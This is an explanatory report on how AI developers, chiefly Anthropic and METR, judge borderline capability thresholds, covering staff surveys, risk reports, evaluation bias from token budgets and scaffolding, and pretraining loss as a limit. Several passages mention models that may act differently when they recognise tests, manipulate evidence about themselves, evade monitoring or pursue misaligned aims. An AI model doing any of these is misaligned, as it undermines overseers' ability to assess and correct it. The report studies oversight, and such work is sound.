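| July 2026 | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or plausibly be a main reason why progress doubles and seems likely to accelerate further |

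Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced both of the 2025 levels with a single definition, although Anthropic continued to compare its models with entry-level researchers.

AI tools might speed up research a great deal while other sources of progress run out, leaving the overall pace unchanged. In the July revision, Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

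If a normal year brings a ninefold increase in effective compute, doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold increase in a year. The company has to compare the current pace with the fastest it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It then has to judge whether AI, rather than extra staff or computing power, plausibly explains much of the difference.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of sixteen

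Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists three sets of automated results for Claude Opus 4.6. On the hard part of SWE-bench Verified, the model solved an average of 21.24 of 45 problems. On an internal suite of machine-learning tasks, it scored at or near the maximum on most. On a second internal suite, built from small versions of research projects Anthropic's staff worked on, it scored 0.613.

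The second suite's designer set its cutoff at 0.6, a judgement about the score below which Anthropic could rule out that a model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.013 above the cutoff, and Anthropic gave no confidence interval with the score. If each task counted only as solved or failed, the suite would need about 5,600 independent tasks for that gap to equal two standard errors.

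On a strict reading, Anthropic could no longer have ruled out the danger. Instead, it surveyed 16 technical staff, asking whether the model, with three months of improvements to its tools and scaffolding, was more likely than not to be able to replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none believed it could.

The staff's reasons are the best argument for asking people. They thought Opus 4.6 could not manage an ambiguous task for a week, did not know the company well enough to set priorities, and had trouble revising a plan when new information came in. Anthropic accepted that the model might be approaching an entry-level researcher's performance on well-defined tasks with clear criteria for success, but the staff were describing more open-ended work, which is hard to score automatically.

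The survey's numbers are less convincing. Staff estimated that the model had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. Anthropic made the sample more representative by including people outside the group of heavy users it had surveyed before, but some of them had used earlier versions of the model.

### How the survey reached zero

The final result was zero out of 16, but five of the 16 had initially given a different answer, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic messaged those five directly and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question again. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as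 a no, though METR expected the company to correct the wording.

Anthropic had disclosed the five initial answers in the model's system card, and METR saw no reason to think the company had pressured anyone. But following up only with people who gave the worrying answer, like rerunning only unwelcome scores, corrects mistakes in only one direction. Suppose that eight of 16 staff really think a model meets the threshold, and that a quarter of each side misreads the question. The first count is still eight, because the mistakes cancel out. If the company then contacts only the eight who answered yes, two of them change to no, but the two who wrongly answered no are never asked, so the count falls to six.

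The survey's wording may also have influenced the staff who took it. The title referred to ASL-4, the next safety level, and the introduction described the survey as a main input for ruling that level in or out. A heading above the key question mentioned capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

METR's more serious complaint was that the lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45%, so the survey could not have shown whether the staff's estimates were above or below a trigger for rounding up, such as 5%. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write any percentage.

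The sample was small too. Even if the 15 people who gave a final answer were a random sample of the technical staff, up to 22% of their colleagues could have held the opposite view, based on the exact 95% interval. METR's experience running randomised trials with software developers also made it sceptical that people can judge AI's effect on their own work.

METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this view mainly on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the risk report. Anthropic's judgement was therefore probably right, but its published reasons were too weak to support it. METR also noticed a gap in the argument, since AI could speed up research dangerously by running all the experiments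 while humans still chose the direction.

### Written arguments in place of fixed levels

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy made judgement the normal way to decide, because it replaced fixed lists of controls for future models with arguments about risk. For automated research, these include a strong argument that even a malicious insider with full access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe.

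The arguments go into the risk reports. In each one, Anthropic has to explain how a harm could occur, present evidence on its models' abilities and behavior, and describe its safeguards and how well they work. It also has to estimate the remaining risk, discuss whether the models have crossed a threshold, and explain why the benefits justify the risk. It has promised to acknowledge a significant risk even if other companies' models contribute most of it. Anthropic had practised the format in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage by its models was very low. The company published two reviews with the report, one internal and one by METR.

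Anthropic's own experts draft each report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. Once the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it, they send it and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At least 200 employees can read the unredacted report.

Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a model that Anthropic has judged to be over the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. This is a weak point in the design, because if Anthropic wrongly judges a model to be below the threshold, the same mistake removes the requirement for outside review. The trust can ask for a review anyway, and Anthropic has so far gone beyond the minimum, with METR publishing five reviews of its risk reports since October 2025.

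When a review is required, the reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with its staff. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on the reasoning and on whether the redactions were justified.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also uses judgement, but it starts from the company's indicative thresholds. If a score crosses one and OpenAI keeps the model in the lower tier, critics can at least ask why. Anthropic gives critics fewer fixed thresholds to check its decisions against and a longer argument for those decisions. At both companies, executives make the final decision.

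In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and sees little in it that would bind Anthropic. Anthropic concedes part of this criticism, acknowledging that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It would prefer outside bodies, ideally backed by governments, to decide which arguments are good enough.

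### Not yet by a factor of two

Judgement doesn't do away with borderline cases. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code going into Anthropic's products. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had become saturated.

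METR read a private version, in which Anthropic sounded less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that "we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than less than two.

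A gap of 0.03 is too small to matter here. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding as capabilities advancing at roughly twice the earlier rate, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3. The choice of models alone moves the estimate by more than 0.03, since counting Anthropic's recent internal models raises one estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

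METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR considered it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed.

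Anthropic can fairly reply that a doubling is not enough under its July definition, which also requires that progress seem likely to accelerate further. That definition took effect only a week before the date the report was based on. The new definition may well describe the danger better, but like xAI's change of honesty test, it makes the verdict harder to compare with earlier ones.

A finding that a model was over the threshold would also have required an outside review of a heavily redacted report, and it could have triggered a promise Anthropic made about competitors. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it must delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The people who chose between "not yet" and "roughly" two therefore worked for a company that might have had to slow down.

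### Do published reasons keep the judges honest?

Critics of judgement expect it to favour release when the judges work for the developer. The follow-up messages and the public wording about the factor of two both fit that expectation, but other decisions don't. Anthropic rounded Opus 4 up to the higher tier, and it gave Claude Mythos 5 extra protection against novel weapons even though it judged the model to be below that threshold. The company could largely use or extend existing safeguards in these cases, so caution was relatively easy. Judgement may be least reliable where the higher tier would mean a long delay.

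Defenders reply that the developer publishes its reasons and outsiders review them. This review has had some effect, since METR found the problem with the 16 answers and, after objecting, expected a correction. Outsiders would have had nothing to correct if Anthropic had published only its verdict.

Review works much less well when the reasons are secret. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access to internal data but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been redacted. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other researchers might have read it differently if they had seen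 it.

Reviewers also depend on the developer for information. METR (2026) based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It ran a few of its own tests during ten business days of access. METR worked without pay, which removes one conflict of interest, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it.

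Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff for the job, that it is too close to the company, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the standards that apply to financial auditors. METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic publicly counts against the idea that it is captured, but Anthropic can still go ahead with a decision that METR disagrees with.

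### Agreement for a different reason

METR's review of another part of the August report shows that two parties can agree on a risk level for different reasons. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, those that might pursue harmful aims of their own, from very low to low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

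The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was relatively lightweight and used only the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

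A tier label of "low" doesn't show why the risk is low, and the reason matters for the next model. If good alignment and monitoring keep the risk low, a more capable model with the same safeguards might also be safe. But if the models are safe mainly because they can't do enough damage, the verdict becomes less reliable with every gain in ability.

A more basic doubt is whether assessors would detect high risk. A low-risk verdict is evidence of low risk only to the extent that they would have reached a different verdict if the risk had been high. Suppose, with invented figures, that assessors give a low-risk verdict to 95% of safe models and 60% of dangerous ones. Someone who put the chance of danger at 10% beforehand should still put it at about 7% after a low-risk verdict. If assessors gave that verdict to only 5% of dangerous models, the chance would fall to about 0.6%.

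AI systems now take part in the assessments too. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes a review by Claude of the misalignment assessment. This may catch errors that people miss, but Anthropic warns in its policy that capable models might manipulate the evidence about themselves, so such a review can't replace an independent one.

### Making a judgement easier to check

A developer can keep the advantages of judgement while limiting how it is used. It can ask each person for a probability in neutral wording, record the answers before any discussion, and follow up with everyone or a random selection. It can write down beforehand which findings would change its mind. If Anthropic had announced before testing Opus 4.6 how it would respond to a score above 0.6, readers could have judged whether it had planned the survey as a second step or used it to avoid the consequences of the score.

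The panel also needs a default for when its members can't agree. Without one, a disagreement usually leaves the model where it is, which for a new model means the lower tier. A developer could require the higher tier's safeguards whenever a set share of the panel, or an outside reviewer, puts the chance that the model crosses the threshold above a published figure. That figure would be another cutoff with its own borderline cases, but it would apply to a judgement of all the evidence instead of to one test.

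The timing of an outside review matters as much as its quality. METR published its verdict on automated research 83 days after Anthropic's August report, and by then Anthropic had released system cards for two newer models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Anthropic has written that it will try to have outside reviews finished before its board and trust consider a report, and that it may require this later. Until Anthropic requires it, an outside reviewer can correct the reasoning for the next model but will often be too late to affect the decision about the current one.

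## Whether sampling noise is the error that matters most

Rules and review panels both rely on measured scores, and most of the calculations so far have treated the errors in those scores as chance. Chance error shrinks as a developer adds tasks. But if testers give a model too little time or poor tools, its score will be too low however many tasks they use. Statisticians call this kind of error bias. If bias is usually the larger error, a developer can make its test ten times longer and still put a borderline model in the wrong tier.

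### How a longer test can mislead

The error in a score is the bias plus the chance error. Squaring this sum and averaging over many repetitions gives

average squared error = bias² + variance

because the chance errors average out to zero and take the cross term with them. The variance is the square of the standard error. For a risk tier, the bias is the gap between the model's average score in the developer's setup and the score that a capable attacker could get out of it.

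Suppose a model would solve 55% of tasks with good tools, so it belongs above a 50% cutoff. The developer tests it with worse tools, and it solves 45% on average, a bias of 10 points.

| | 40 tasks | 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 7.9 points | 2.5 points |
| Typical total error (square root of the average squared error) | 12.7 points | 10.3 points |
| How often the usual 95% interval contains 55% | 78% | 2% |
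| Chance that the model gets the lower tier | 68% | 97.5% |

Running ten times as many tasks barely reduces the total error, and it makes assigning the model to the wrong tier almost certain. The narrow interval would also mislead a careful reader, because it measures only how much the score would vary in the same flawed setup.

Near a score of 50%, bias and sampling noise contribute equally to the error when the number of tasks is 0.25 / bias². That is 25 tasks for a bias of 10 points (0.1), 100 tasks for 5 points and 625 for 2 points. If a test has more tasks than this, the developer has more to gain from finding the bias than from adding tasks.

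### The effect of a larger budget

Testers usually cap how many tokens (small pieces of text) an agent can process. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the outside lab Irregular raised these caps on some of their private hacking tests. According to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could put it over a threshold.

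AISI later tried larger budgets in other fields. Its *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software engineering tests by about 25%. It also estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. For the best models on hacking tasks, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest ones first. No model finished a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens.

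At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so cost is unlikely to hold attackers to a small token cap. In a separate comparison of seven models on two simulated networks, AISI found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. These gains required no particular technical skill from the person running the model.

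More tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suspects that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), from the government institutes' joint exercise, found that even on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, one model made negligible gains when testers greatly increased its budget. That model had been hitting the limit on 81% of the tasks it failed, so hitting a limit doesn't prove that the limit caused the failure.

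*Claw-Eval* (2026) shows how much the effect of reasoning budget can differ between models. It tested two models at low, medium and high budgets on the same 161 tasks, and counted a task only if the model passed it in all three attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 32.3% to 55.9%, a gain of about six standard errors. GPT-5.4 rose from 57.8% to 60.2%, a gain of less than one standard error, and did slightly better on medium than on high. With a cutoff of 50%, the budget would have changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's tier but not GPT-5.4's.

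Setting the cutoff with the same token budget used for testing would cancel the bias only if a small budget lowered every model's score by the same amount. But AISI finds that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. For models released over the past year, progress in hacking looked about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A correction based on last year's models would therefore be too small for this year's.

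### Tools, question formats and faulty tasks

The software around a model, called scaffolding, can matter even more. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the memory flaws. With new scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and Barnett and Thiergart thought that later models, trained to work as agents, might depend less on scaffolding.

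They conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but never an upper bound, because no one can tell whether a better method would have drawn out more capability. If that is right, ruling out a tier is impossible in principle. For misuse, though, they require only that testers be better than attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model. Testers have some advantages, such as access to versions of the model that don't refuse and the ability to train it further for the test, but they lose these if someone steals the model's weights.

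Ruling out a tier also requires tasks hard enough for the model to fail. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that such tasks are becoming scarce and suggests using unsolved problems. But failure on an unsolved problem may be only weak evidence that a model would fail at the much easier work needed for a weapon or a cyberattack.

The format of the questions can also bias a score. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a model scored 90% on a multiple-choice test of social bias and 99% on the same questions without answer choices. That test measures behavior, so this error affects acceptance limits too. The effect varied in direction between tests, so a developer can't correct for it with a standard allowance.

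Faulty questions usually lower the scores of strong models. According to Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, contain errors, so it is hard to score much above 93% legitimately. Contamination raises scores, because a model trained on the answers will look more capable than it is.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently from how they would in ordinary use. Developers expect this to become more common. It could bias a score in either direction, and a longer test of the same kind wouldn't reveal the bias.

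### Comparing bias with chance

The next table shows some of these differences as multiples of the standard error for a score near 50% on a test of 40 or 400 unrelated tasks. It includes the earlier figures for Anthropic's comparison of computing setups and the change of prompt in the joint exercise.

| What the testers changed, or what was wrong | Size | Standard errors with 40 tasks | Standard errors with 400 tasks |
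|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding, GPT-4 Turbo | 66 points | 8.4 | 26 |
| Reasoning budget, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.6 points | 3.0 | 9.4 |
| Answer options removed | 9 points | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Faulty questions in MMLU | Up to 6.5 points | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Computing resources | 6 points | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| One change of prompt | 5.7 points | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Reasoning budget, GPT-5.4 | 2.4 points | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Sampling noise and bias are often about the same size on a test of 40 tasks, but bias is usually larger on a test of 400. Researchers are more likely to publish large effects than small ones, so the effects in the table probably overstate the typical bias. Even so, all but the last are more than twice the standard error of a 400-task test.

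Sampling noise is still the largest source of error where data are expensive to collect, as in Anthropic's small bioweapons trial. More participants would have reduced that noise, even if the trial had other flaws.

A developer with a fixed budget may have to choose between the two errors. Suppose it can afford 800 million tokens, and its model follows AISI's example, rising in equal steps per doubling from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million. If 30% is the right answer and every attempt uses its full allowance, the choices look like this:

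| Tasks | Tokens per task | Average score | Bias | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2 million | 5% | 25 points | 1.1 points | 25.0 points |
| 80 | 10 million | 17.5% | 12.5 points | 4.2 points | 13.2 points |
| 32 | 25 million | 24.6% | 5.4 points | 7.6 points | 9.3 points |
| 16 | 50 million | 30% | 0 points | 11.5 points | 11.5 points |

The test with the smallest standard error is by far the worst of the four. But a leading developer rarely needs to make this choice for hacking tasks, because running 400 tasks with 50 million tokens each would cost about $4,000 at $10 a run.

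Testers can also check for this bias without a second set of runs. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recommends running each task once with a large budget, then using the record to work out what the score would have been had the agent stopped sooner. If the score is still rising at the end of the budget, it is only a minimum, and a score just under the cutoff is poor evidence that the model belongs in the lower tier.

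### A precise measure that sorts models wrongly

A developer could look for a measure with less noise than a test of a few hundred tasks. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed pretraining loss as a measure that developers might share. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so people often use the two names for the same idea.

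*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most methods of building AI only harness the intelligence that comes from the simple process of prediction. If so, loss would track the source of new abilities, including ones for which nobody has written a test. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 but can't predict what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

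OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The recent fall coincided with a burst of new abilities, which supports Pachocki's view that loss measures something important.

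Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool, but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures he used, which set OpenAI's losses beside Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The last column below adds an invented limit that forbids any loss under 0.89.

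| Model | Loss | Capability index | Under a limit of 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 | Stopped |

The limit would stop GPT-4.5 and allow o3, which scores 12 points higher. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro an index of 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. If the ranges for OpenAI's models were similar, GPT-4.5's would end at about 141 and o3's would begin at about 147. Measuring the loss more precisely wouldn't help, because the order is wrong, not just uncertain. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one, which makes it a poor basis for ruling out a tier.

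The same weakness shows up over longer periods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came after pretraining. He still considers loss a useful measure, and loss has improved again with GPT-5.3 and its successors.

Comparisons between companies add another bias because companies divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100, a company that divides the passage into 100 tokens reports a loss of 1.00 per token, and one that divides it into 130 reports 0.77. Davidmanheim objects that an unadjusted limit would make Anthropic's models look closer to it. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is easy.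 They are right about the arithmetic, since one can divide the total loss by the number of characters, but the companies would also have to use the same text.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks a limit on how low a model's loss can go would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing AI development. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, show that developers could evade it. A model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite loss on text containing that letter, so it would pass any limit even if it were extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. Larsen and his coauthors also find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone. Developers could also keep discovering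 better training methods while the limit was in force, and progress would jump if the limit were lifted or the methods were stolen.

These points count strongly against using loss by itself, but they don't refute Pachocki's proposal, which includes other measurements. Kaplan would combine a capability index measured after all training with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and an estimate of how much AI speeds up research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also suggests a capability index, with some private benchmarks so that developers can't tune their models to it. Such an index would still have the biases of the tests it combines, including those caused by budgets that are too small.

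### Whether outsiders can recognise a borderline score

To recognise a borderline score, a reader needs the cutoff, the number of tasks and runs, and some idea of the bias. Developers often leave out at least one of these, and neither xAI's honesty scores nor Claude Opus 4.6's borderline research score came with an interval. AISI observes that some organisations now report token limits and similar constraints, but not consistently. *CT0* (2026) argues that a Cybench score reported without a budget "measures the budget as much as the model". *Frontier Lag* (2026) similarly argues that when an academic paper makes a claim about a model's abilities but leaves out the test setup, the claim applies only to that setup.

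The frameworks give readers little help. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on 65 risk-management criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its thresholds used words like "severe" with no measurable conditions. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, so better frameworks were possible. These scores cover only written promises, and a company may report its results better or worse than its framework suggests.

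The Future of Life Institute compared 2025 versions of the frameworks with the EU's code of practice. It found no clear link between Anthropic's or OpenAI's thresholds and particular tests or numbers. Only xAI had firm numerical limits, and it had not tied them to any threat or safeguard. xAI has since dropped its limit on dishonesty.

Some thresholds may be impossible to check even with full disclosure. OpenAI's top tier for AI research includes achieving a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* argues that such a speed-up might already be within the measurement error. It cites an Epoch AI estimate of algorithmic progress in pretraining with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a threefold range for one of the best-measured trends in the field. A fivefold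 change is larger than that range, but an estimate based on a few months of data would be much less certain than Epoch's, which is based on years of data.

Laws now require more disclosure, though mainly of frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be liable for up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. This could discourage the precision readers need, because it is much easier to show that a company broke a promise to act at 46% on a named test than a promise to act "as appropriate".

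*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also make large developers publish their frameworks ("New York RAISE Act", The Paypers, November 2026). Publishing a framework doesn't in itself show how many tasks a score is based on, so much depends on how closely officials examine the results.

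The EU's code is more specific about thresholds. Companies that sign it commit to making their thresholds clear and measurable, explaining how these guide decisions, and justifying why the approach keeps people safe. They send these explanations to the EU's AI Office, so it may be able to recognise a borderline score when the public can't. OpenAI's policy proposal for the United States is much vaguer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the proposal covers overriding state laws in far more detail than measurement methods or threshold definitions.

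### Measurements that would settle the question

Researchers could measure bias directly by having several teams test the same model. Suppose five teams each choose their own tools and budgets and run the same 400 tasks once. Because the tasks are the same, the teams' scores can differ only because of run-to-run variance and differences in setup. Under Miller's assumption about difficulty, run-to-run variance alone would give a standard deviation of about 2 points between teams. If the actual standard deviation were 6 points, differences in setup alone would have a standard deviation of about 5.6 points, since variances add.

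This experiment would miss weaknesses that all the teams shared. To find those, a developer could retest a released model a year later on the original tasks, with the best tools and budgets then available. The model would be unchanged, so contamination couldn't explain a higher score. If scores typically rose by less than one standard error, developers would do best to write more tasks. If they rose by three or four standard errors, developers should spend the money on better tools and longer runs, and add the typical rise to their safety margins.

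Measuring contamination requires a different comparison, between a model's scores on old public questions and its scores on new private ones of equal difficulty. Equal difficulty is hard to ensure, but evaluators can check it with models trained before the public questions appeared, which should score equally well on both sets if the difficulty matches.

AISI is also trying to predict a model's score at a large budget from small-budget runs. If that works, developers could report an estimate of the bias along with the standard error. They could test the method now on their older models by comparing its predictions with the scores from actual large-budget runs.
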